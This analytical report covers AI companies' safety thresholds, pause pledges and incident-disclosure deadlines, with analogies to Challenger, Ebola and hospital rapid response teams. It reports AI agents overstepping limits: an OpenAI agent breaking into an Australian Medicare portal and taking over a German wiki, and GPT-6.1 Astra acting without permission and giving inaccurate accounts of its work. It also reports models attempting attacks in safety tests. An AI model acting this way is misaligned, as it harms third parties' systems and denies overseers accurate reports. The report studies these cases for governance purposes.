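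The commission stressed the pressure on Thiokol's managers, concluding that they had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed about the main cause, arguing in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers mostly followed their organisation's accepted rules. On earlier flights, engineers had found damage that the original design did not allow for. Each time, they studied the damage, explained it, and certified through the formal review process that the risk was acceptable. The next safe flight then seemed to confirm their judgement. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

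By January 1986, O-ring damage was a known and formally documented problem. NASA also expected numerical evidence, and the engineers who opposed the launch had mostly a strong feeling that lower temperatures made the problem worse. According to Vaughan, the managers who dismissed that feeling believed they were being rigorous. More honest managers following the same rules could have made the same decision, so replacing the managers would not have been enough to prevent the accident.

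The two explanations are compatible, because the rules determined what counted as evidence and the pressure to launch may have determined who had to supply it. The emails, if the employees described them fairly, fit the commission's account better, because OpenAI's executives gave the schedule as their reason. Vaughan's argument better explains why on-call staff let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June, since nothing terrible had happened yet and that can make strange behaviour look normal.

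Pressure and normalisation call for different thresholds. To resist pressure, a threshold should require a pause unless someone can show that continuing is safe, as OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts does. To resist normalisation, a threshold should give a repeated anomaly more weight than the first, even if none has caused harm.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

NASA's managers could at least be accused of departing from their normal practice. A company can avoid that accusation by changing the practice first.

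Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework of its kind, in September 2023. The policy set capability levels and the safeguards required at each. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's original pledge to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its ability to keep them safe fell behind. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment.

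Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high, and by the time a long laboratory study had finished, more powerful models were available. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic hoped, and the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the highest levels. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

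The ambiguity alone would not justify dropping the pledge. When Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it assumed the model had and added the safeguards. This is sensible as long as the safeguards exist, but if they don't, an ambiguous test result could stop the company's development indefinitely while its competitors continued. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

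The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company must publish a roadmap of safety goals and will grade its own progress, but the goals are not "hard commitments". It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months that includes any gaps between its safeguards and its recommendations for the industry. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances, but these did not yet apply to Anthropic's models in February.

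The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that Anthropic had basically given up on firm barriers to releasing a model and would instead rely on arguments it found reasonable. He still thought breaking the commitment openly was better than breaking it silently later or changing the policy just before a release.

An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that the text had specifically warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee accepted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was making commitments it could not later undo. A critic replied on the LessWrong copy of the post that this was more than an impression, because Anthropic staff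 had told him over a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it accountable.

Both of them can be right, because a document can allow for revision while the people who describe it promise something firmer. But the pledge was never going to be much use in a race, because the text allowed Anthropic to set it aside when competitors were moving quickly without similar limits, which is when Anthropic would most want to.

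Suppose a researcher at Anthropic finds next year that the safeguards for a new model are inadequate. Under the old policy, she could have asked for a pause, and her managers would have had to grant it, dispute her findings or publicly change the rule. Under the new policy, they can continue and disclose the gap in a report up to six months later. She can still argue for a pause, but she has to persuade them without a rule that requires one.

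InfoCom, a Greek technology site citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic has since delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and described the decision as independent of any security incidents. The delay suggests that a company may pause even without a pledge. Outsiders can't predict or check such a decision, though, because no published threshold required it.

### Exceptions in OpenAI's framework

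OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities (the framework's two danger levels) without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It would then have to judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

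The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm once criminals can get dangerous help from a rival's model. This argument has some merit, and the public acknowledgement would at least make the change visible. But the requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival is weak when the rival has almost none, since one modest filter would satisfy it. Most of the protection therefore comes from the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself. If every developer adopted the same clause, the most careless company could lead all the others to weaken their safeguards.

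OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its main announcements about Astra. A narrower dispute over how to read the existing rules has had more practical effect. Fortune (2026) reports that in February GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach High on cybersecurity. Safety experts claimed that the framework then required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and said this model had not been shown to do so.

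The framework gives each side some support. The phrase about long-range autonomy appears in the description of the risk but not in the list of required safeguards, which calls for protection against misalignment in any large-scale internal use. OpenAI's reading makes sense if the safeguards exist only to address that risk, but a stricter reader would say that the company added a condition to its own rule. Either way, the framework leaves the decision with OpenAI, where an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee provides oversight.

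### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

In August 2026, a threshold in the same framework did slow OpenAI down. The framework classes a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, met this definition. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

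OpenAI acted on preliminary tests because it couldn't show that Astra was below the threshold. NASA's launch reviews were supposed to work the same way.

By 1 September, OpenAI had proof that Astra could find and exploit software flaws. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In separate work led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, the first model to reach that level.

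OpenAI then judged its safeguards good enough for a release. At first it limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. The public version refused more requests and had a monitor that could halt a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that OpenAI warned customers to expect false alarms, including on work unrelated to security. OpenAI therefore accepted a somewhat worse product as well as the delay.

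It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its rule exactly. For a Critical model, the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified standards for adequate safeguards and security. OpenAI halted some of the work and continued the rest under new controls. That complies if the new controls amounted to a Critical standard, but the company did not say whether they did. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting the framework, eleven days after it had said it couldn't rule out that Astra had already reached Critical.

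The decision to release also depended on tests that OpenAI designed and ran. In one, based on the hardest tasks from the Hugging Face evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute later found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. Both results may be accurate, since the tests covered different situations and a company that has just had an incident may become very good at testing for it.

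### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version, in October as planned. The model performed worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The original Wall Street Journal report did not name them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. The model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

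One benefit of the new model was that it was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. Persistence is a large part of what customers want from an agent, but it can also lead the agent to exceed the limits of its task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off. She said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on reporting its work to users, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

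OpenAI has not published that bar. It could be a score the company fixed before the tests or a judgment it made after seeing the results. A fixed score would also constrain the next release, whereas a judgment could change with the company's circumstances. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company was holding back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, so OpenAI may still release a version of the model.

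The decision suggests that OpenAI had learned something since the one about GPT-4o. A poor result on deception helped to stop a launch in 2026, which it would not normally have done in early 2025. The rules OpenAI adopted after GPT-4o covered this kind of problem, though OpenAI has not said that they were responsible.

### Does it take public harm?

Both Astra decisions came after the Hugging Face intrusion. The table lists them alongside earlier cases in which a company had a warning or a threshold to consider.

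| Case | Evidence | Cost of acting | Public harm already? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's added safeguards, May 2025 | Models near a biological threshold | Affordable | No | Added the safeguards |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers' impressions | A delayed update | No | Launched |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Reached High on cybersecurity | More safeguards | No | Read the requirement narrowly |
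| Employees' emails, before July 2026 | Concerns about thin monitoring | Slower tests | No | Reportedly kept to the schedule |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Tests and expert attacks | Delayed work, limited access | Yes | Paused some work, restricted access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Two worse safety results | A lost release date | Yes | Held back |

In its August post, OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the intrusion and Astra's test results. In September, it said the two-week training pause followed the incident. It had therefore already begun to tighten its controls when Astra approached the threshold. Without the intrusion, it might have read the instruction to halt development as narrowly as it had read the requirement for GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

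OpenAI was under even greater scrutiny when it made its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. It had just paused other work after an agent reached the internet in September, and earlier that month Sam Altman had joined calls for the industry to slow down. Releasing a model that tests had shown to be more deceptive would have been embarrassing. But OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, when it would have most wanted a new model to show.

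The cases also differed in ways other than public harm. The evidence about the Astra models came from formal tests, so leaders could compare each model with its predecessor or with a written definition. The GPT-4o testers had only an impression, and the two employees were warning about a missing safeguard rather than a bad result. The Astra warnings also came from a process that leaders had set up to advise them on releases, whereas the employees had to write to executives themselves. Six cases that differ in so many ways can't show which difference mattered most.

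Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025 are the best evidence that a threshold can work before a disaster. Nobody had used its models to make a biological weapon and the test results were ambiguous, but the company still acted as though the model had crossed the threshold. It also found the burden reasonable, which suggests only that companies will follow a threshold before any public harm when the burden is small. In these six cases, a company gave up development time or a release date only after its agents had attacked someone.

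If that pattern is real, the remedy is to reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution, and both companies now argue for this. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause had put the company at a disadvantage. They proposed common capability thresholds that developers could cross only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient, so that careful companies would not fall behind, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for dropping its pledge in February, although OpenAI based its argument on a pause it had actually made.

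OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the improvement from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, which outsiders can't check. A shared threshold based on such figures would rely on each company to report how close it was to the threshold, and OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify who would enforce it.

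## Telling governments and the people affected

OpenAI may have protected people from future incidents by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. After an incident, the people who need protection are often outside the company and don't know that anything is wrong. OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had broken into a health statistics website, although its own staff knew for about 30 of those days.

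### The deadlines

California, New York and the European Union have each set deadlines for AI developers to report incidents, and OpenAI added voluntary targets of its own in September 2026.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who is told | Maximum penalty | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; within 24 hours, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
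| New York, RAISE Act | Determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An office in the Department of Financial Services; within 24 hours, a suitable authority | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Becoming aware of a serious incident with a high-risk AI system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The market regulator in the country where it happened | Set by each member state | Not in practice until the rules on high-risk systems apply, from December 2027 |
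| EU Code of Practice | Becoming aware that the company's model was involved | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | None in the Code; under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
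| OpenAI's own targets | Not specified in press reports | 6 business days if ready to disclose; 12 after a minor investigation; no fixed limit for complex cases | The public | None | Voluntary, since September 2026 |

The California figures come from the text of SB 53 in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York figures come from the amended bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The European deadlines come from Article 73 and the Code's chapter on safety and security. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported OpenAI's targets in the Axios article *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.

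Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report incidents "without undue delay", but sets no number of days. The limits of two and fifteen days that Fortune (2026) attributes to it come from the Code, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act.

The American penalties are small. They apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so California's maximum is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. New York's amendment cut its original maximums of $10 million and $30 million by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Smaller companies that train frontier models have the same duty to report incidents, but neither state's penalty clause mentions them. The European maximum of 3% of turnover is large enough to affect a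 company's decision, but only if the regulator would impose it.

If a developer's agent breaks into someone else's system, none of the four sets of rules requires the developer to tell the system's owner. The reports go to a regulator, and in California and New York they are exempt from public records laws. California's officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, a list that does not include foreign governments. New York's officials may pass one to "other governmental entities", which is broad enough to include them. The public gets an annual summary with the companies' names removed, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

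OpenAI's framework is broader than SB 53 because it covers publication and, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, includes incidents that caused no harm. It therefore covers many near misses that SB 53 leaves out. Its weakest part is the slower track, which Fried and Sabin say will generally apply to complex cases involving third parties. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating such a case, but it has set no deadline for doing so, even though these are the incidents in which an outsider most needs a prompt warning. Publishing a security flaw before its owner has fixed it can help attackers, which is a reason to delay the public announcement but not to delay telling the owner.

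### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the Australian case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November 2026. An internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. It got in early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave the date as 18 July, but the tabled documents and most other reports give June.

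The agent had found a way to run commands on the government's server through the public website without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, while searching old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time. The message went to an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff checked that inbox once a day and it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, and nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Another week passed before the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it. Albanese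 announced the breach on 24 September, 98 days after it happened.

He complained about the delay and the way OpenAI had given notice. On 6 October, OpenAI's Jason Kwon apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said the company would now notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated, and that it was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025 for other breaches.

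Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive", so the agent itself did little damage. The delay was still a security problem, because OpenAI knew about a flaw in a government server for about a month before the government did, and anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it. The government has since closed the portal and moved the data.

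### When a company is held to know

If any of these deadlines had applied, the date by which OpenAI had to give notice would have depended mostly on when the notice period began. The table gives that date for three possible starting points. The last starting point is invented and assumes that OpenAI's investigators reached a firm conclusion on 9 September, just before the company sent its email.

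| Deadline | From the access, 18 June | From the discovery, 11 August | From a firm conclusion, 9 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York) | 21 June | 14 August | 12 September |
| 5 days (EU Code, cybersecurity breach) | 23 June | 16 August | 14 September |
| 15 days (California; Article 73; EU Code, other serious harm) | 3 July | 26 August | 24 September |

If the deadlines ran from the discovery, OpenAI's email of 10 September was 27 days late under New York's standard, 25 days late under the Code's standard for a cyber breach and 15 days late under California's. If they ran from a firm conclusion, the email met all three. OpenAI's own targets of six and twelve business days would have expired on 19 and 27 August, but they apply to publication, and this case belonged on the track with no time limit.

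New York's legislators seem to have anticipated the problem. Under the RAISE Act, the 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has, so it can't postpone the deadline by leaving its investigation open. Under SB 53, they start only on "discovering" an incident, and a lawyer could argue that a company has not discovered an incident until it has confirmed it. A company that doesn't yet have all the facts can still report on time, because both laws let it file an amended report later, and the Code accepts a brief first report followed by further ones at least every four weeks.

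"Reasonable belief" leaves open whose belief counts. In May, before the Hugging Face attack, some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs that the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about. If any employee's knowledge counts as the company's, a 15-day clock would have started in May. If only the knowledge of its lawyers or senior managers counts, a company can delay the deadline by passing warnings up slowly. A company could avoid this dispute by naming the person whose knowledge starts the clock and setting a time limit for alerting them. Anthropic's incident commander might be able to fill this role.

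Even the strictest version of these rules would have affected only part of the 84-day delay, because the deadline starts when a company learns of an incident, and OpenAI was unaware of the intrusion for 54 days. Such a deadline could even lengthen the time before discovery by discouraging companies from searching old records, since they would have to report any incidents they found. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it reviewed what it called billions of runs. One solution is to require developers to search, and to penalise them less for incidents they find and report late than for failing to look. Starting the deadline at the time of the incident would be too harsh, since it would punish companies for missing things that nobody could reasonably have noticed.

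The rules mostly didn't cover this case, although everything above assumes they did. Nobody was injured and the damage was far from catastrophic, so the break-in almost certainly fell outside SB 53, and the RAISE Act was not yet in force. A research agent is not obviously a high-risk system under Article 73. The Code is the closest fit because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches and OpenAI has signed it, but the victim was outside Europe and the model was unreleased. Even if OpenAI had reported to Brussels or Sacramento within the deadline, Australia would have heard only if an official in one of those places had passed the report on.

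A case from Germany shows that even a European incident may not clearly fit any of the categories. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and filled it with their own posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that this is not clearly a serious cybersecurity breach or a serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI filed a report, but the European Commission would not say when it arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether the company met any deadline.

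### Why companies wait

The best-supported explanation for the month between OpenAI's discovery and its email is that the company was waiting until it knew more. Kwon implied this when he told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information". Engineers like to understand a fault before describing it to others, and a wrong account can cause alarm or send the victim looking in the wrong place. But OpenAI knew by mid-August that its agent had got into the server, and it could have told Services Australia that much in two sentences.

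Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's security team may have handled the case as a discovery about Australia's software, when it was also an intrusion by OpenAI. This is an inference from the address OpenAI used and the content of its message. Security researchers who find a flaw in someone else's website usually report it to an inbox like that one, and they often take weeks to check their findings first. OpenAI's message described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and supporting evidence, as a researcher's might. Handling the case this way would explain both the delay and the generic address without anyone having wanted to hide anything.

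OpenAI also had plausible commercial reasons to wait. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, and was already under criticism for the Hugging Face attack. It also faced some legal risk, since Albanese has said that the Australian inquiry will consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. On 16 September, OpenAI published its new disclosure framework with six examples of misbehaviour, but left out the Medicare breach, which it had known about for five weeks. The slow track could account for the omission, as Tom's Hardware notes. The omission was also convenient for OpenAI, because the six examples were much less embarrassing than a break-in at a foreign government's website.

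None of this proves that OpenAI delayed for commercial reasons, and the company has published nothing that connects the timing to its share sale or its reputation. The disclosure itself is some evidence against a commercial motive, because Australia's security agencies had not detected the intrusion and OpenAI could have concealed it by saying nothing. A company might still disclose an incident but choose a convenient time to do it. That is a much smaller fault than concealment, and a disclosure deadline would be a more fitting response than prosecution.

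Fortune has somewhat stronger evidence about the wiki. Unnamed OpenAI staff told the magazine that executives had pressed for silence, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. Both statements could be true, because the executives may not have been lawyers. Without the messages, readers have to weigh the word of anonymous employees against that of a company with an obvious interest in the answer.

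Delays can also have an ordinary administrative cause. Financial Express reports that OpenAI used to collect several examples of misbehaviour and publish them together. This would help explain why it published six incidents on 16 September, 38 to 114 days after finding them. It had found one on 9 August, another on 9 July and several on 25 May. Reporting in batches can save staff time, but it delays publication of the earlier cases.

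Governments also have reasons to control when a breach is announced. In the tabled messages, Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Albanese made his statement two weeks after OpenAI's email. Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, explained that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave a technical briefing on 22 September. OpenAI had waited for much the same reason.

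### The meeting of 11 February

On 11 February 2026, the day after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, a representative of the British Columbia government met OpenAI to discuss the company's interest in opening an office in Canada. Provincial officials say OpenAI did not mention that it might have evidence about the killer, Van Rootselaar, whose account it had closed eight months earlier. They say OpenAI asked its provincial contact the next day for help in reaching the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. OpenAI says it contacted the police on its own initiative after learning of the attack and gave them information about Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT.

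Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI may have said nothing to the province on Wednesday and then approached the police on Thursday. It is not known whether the employees at the meeting had anything to disclose. Police named the killer the same day, and staff who were there to talk about an office may not have heard that colleagues had banned her in June.

The company may have kept silent for commercial reasons, since it hoped to open an office and would not have wanted to begin by explaining that it had decided against calling the police. This is an inference from the circumstances, because the officials can't say why they weren't told. The company may also have had a legitimate reason, since an official who deals with investment is the wrong person to receive evidence in a murder inquiry.

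The delay probably did little harm, as the attack was over and the killer was dead. It is more worrying that OpenAI, which had a rule for when to contact the police, then reportedly needed a provincial official's help to find the right officers. In September it sent its notice about Medicare to an inbox for the general public. In both cases, someone at OpenAI had decided to warn a government before the company knew whom to contact.

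### The World Health Organization and Ebola

Evidence of motive is scarce in the AI cases because most internal messages are private. The record is much fuller for the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, when officials at the World Health Organization (WHO) wrote down their diplomatic reasons for not raising the alarm.

Guinea confirmed the Ebola outbreak in late March 2014, and cases soon appeared in neighbouring Liberia. On 31 March, Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity treating patients there, called the outbreak unprecedented because the cases were so widely scattered. A WHO spokesman played this down. By late June, the disease had reached Sierra Leone and the charity was warning that the epidemic was out of control.

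WHO's strongest alarm at the time was a "public health emergency of international concern". Its International Health Regulations define this as an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. The director-general, then Margaret Chan, decides whether to declare one, with advice from a committee of experts. Ebola had crossed at least two borders by early June, so it was already a strong candidate.

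The Associated Press reported in March 2015, based on internal emails and documents, that WHO staff had raised the possibility of a declaration about two months before Chan made one. Senior officials opposed it because they worried that it would anger the affected countries, damage their economies or interfere with the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. A memo of 10 June warned that even calling the committee together could look like a "hostile act" and might make the governments less willing to cooperate. Sylvie Briand, who ran the department for epidemic diseases, later defended the delay and compared declaring an emergency in a poor country to signing its death warrant.

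Chan convened the committee in early August and declared an emergency on 8 August. Nearly 1,000 people had died by then, and the final toll was more than 11,300.

The emails prove that officials considered diplomacy and trade when they argued against an alarm, but not that Chan waited for those reasons. She also had medical grounds for doubt. Every earlier Ebola outbreak had ended after at most a few hundred cases, and new infections in Guinea had fallen during the spring. It is also hard to say how many lives an earlier declaration would have saved, since a declaration brings no doctors or money by itself. More than nine in ten of the deaths came after Chan's declaration.

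Even so, in July 2015 a panel that WHO had appointed under Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in declaring the emergency. The panel also found that the officials' fears had some basis, because nearly a quarter of WHO's member states had imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended. Countries that report an outbreak honestly often suffer for it, and the panel saw this as a strong disincentive to report the next one.

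WHO had no profit motive, but its officials still delayed warning the public. They relied on governments for access to patients and information, and a warning would have embarrassed those governments. An AI company that wants contracts, investment or friendly regulation from a government is in a similar position. Removing the profit motive would therefore probably not be enough to ensure that outsiders are warned promptly.

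### Grading the alarm

The Stocking panel thought part of the problem was that WHO had no formal step between declaring a global emergency and not declaring one. When the only way to raise the alarm is very disruptive, a careful official will wait for a lot of evidence, and by the time she has it the disease has spread.

Suppose, as an invented example, that ignoring a real epidemic does 100 units of harm and declaring a false emergency does 25, mostly through lost trade. By the formula for setting a threshold, an official who can only declare an emergency or stay silent should declare one when the chance of an epidemic exceeds 25/125, or 20%. Now suppose she can also issue a lower alert, which does 1 unit of harm if it proves unnecessary and prevents a quarter of the harm if the epidemic is real. She should issue it when the chance exceeds 1/26, or about 4%. At a 10% chance, she should therefore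 send the lower alert, although she would have been right to stay silent without that option.

The panel recommended an intermediate level of this kind, and in 2016 a committee reviewing the International Health Regulations proposed one called an "International Public Health Alert". WHO's members did not adopt it. In January 2020, the experts advising WHO on the new coronavirus split over whether to recommend declaring an emergency. They complained about the "restrictive binary nature" of the choice and asked for an intermediate level. WHO declared an emergency a week later.

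The members finally added a level in June 2024, but they put it above the existing alarm. It came into force in September 2025. The director-general can now declare a "pandemic emergency" when a communicable disease is, or is at high risk of, spreading widely across several countries, overwhelming health systems, and causing serious social and economic disruption. The disease must also need a rapid international response that goes well beyond health ministries. The negotiators dropped a lower "early action alert" that had been in drafts of the amendments.

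This does little about the problem the panel identified. An official facing the situation of June 2014 would still have to choose between an international emergency and no formal alarm. The new level may help indirectly if it makes the old one seem less drastic to governments, but it could also tempt them to wait for the higher level before acting.

An intermediate alert has drawbacks too. Officials who are afraid to declare an emergency could issue the lower alert and stop there, delaying the alarm it was meant to speed up. If they issue it often, people will learn to ignore it. Some countries might also close their borders at the lower level, which would make it almost as damaging as a declaration. The argument for grading depends on the lower alert doing little damage, and WHO can't guarantee that.

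The harm from a mistaken lower alert is easier to limit in AI incidents, because a company can give the alert privately. If OpenAI had written to Services Australia on 12 August that an agent had got in through a particular flaw, and that more details would follow, the agency would have spent only a few hours checking if the notice was mistaken. It would not have needed to tell the public, and nobody's trade would have suffered. California's law has no lower alert, since it requires reports only of critical safety incidents. OpenAI's "initial notice" is closer to one, although the company designed it for publication, and Kwon's promise to notify affected parties immediately is closer still.

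A short early warning is more likely to be mistaken for a hoax, so it has to reach someone who knows the sender. The RAISE Act partly addresses this by requiring large developers to give New York the names of three people whom officials can contact with questions. Neither New York nor California requires governments to give developers a similar list of officials.

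## Giving frontline staff the power to escalate or stop

A company can warn outsiders early only if its staff raise the problem early, when the evidence often falls short of any written threshold. The testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off had no score to support their concern. A *concern criterion* would have helped them, because it lets a worker escalate when she is worried, even if no measurement has crossed a threshold. *Stop authority* gives a named person or role the right to halt work at once, without approval. It needs tighter limits than a concern criterion, which only obliges a colleague to look at the problem, because it interrupts the work before anyone else has looked.

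AI companies have published almost no evidence about either design. The best evidence comes from hospitals, which have combined numerical triggers with a concern criterion since the 1990s and tested the combination in trials.

### How a rapid response call works

Patients who have a cardiac arrest on an ordinary ward have often been getting worse for hours. *Rapid response systems* (Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon, 2015) reports a median warning time of six hours. A rapid response team, also called a medical emergency team, brings intensive-care skills to the ward during that time.

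The hospital gives staff a list of calling criteria. Most are limits on breathing rate, heart rate, blood pressure or mental state, such as a heart rate above 140 beats a minute, and the list often ends with "staff worried". A nurse whose patient meets any one of these can call the team. The team examines the patient at the bedside, starts treatment such as fluids or help with breathing, and decides whether the patient needs intensive care. In the studies that Maharaj and colleagues reviewed, about a third of calls led straight to intensive care, and about a tenth were followed by a new order not to attempt resuscitation.

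Hospitals differ in how much weight they give a nurse's worry. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, distinguish schemes in which worry is enough by itself from schemes that add it to a score based on vital signs. In a combined scheme, the nurse can't get help until the vital signs also worsen, which removes much of the benefit of asking whether she is worried. An AI company would have the same problem if it let a reviewer's worry count only when a user had already named a target and a means.

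### The MERIT trial

*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports the largest test of these teams, which randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as before. After two months of baseline measurements, the hospitals introducing teams spent four months training staff, with lectures, videos, posters and a copy of the criteria on every identity badge. The investigators then counted cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care for six months.

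Staff in the hospitals with the new teams made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the other hospitals. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, deaths and unplanned admissions was 5.31 per 1,000 with the teams and 5.86 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

One reason may be that staff often didn't call the team. Among patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called it for only 30%. *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult* (Chrysochoou and Gunn, 2006) treats this as the call rate for everyone who met the criteria, but the figure leaves out patients who never reached intensive care, so the overall rate could be higher or lower.

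A low call rate would hide most of the benefit of even a very good team. Suppose an early visit prevents a third of these events, and staff call the team in 30% of the cases where a visit would work. Events would then fall by only 10%, close to the 9% difference in the trial. The trial was designed to detect a 30% fall. Events were also rarer than expected and the hospitals more varied, and the investigators later estimated that they would have needed more than 100 hospitals. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the team was useful but seldom called or had no effect.

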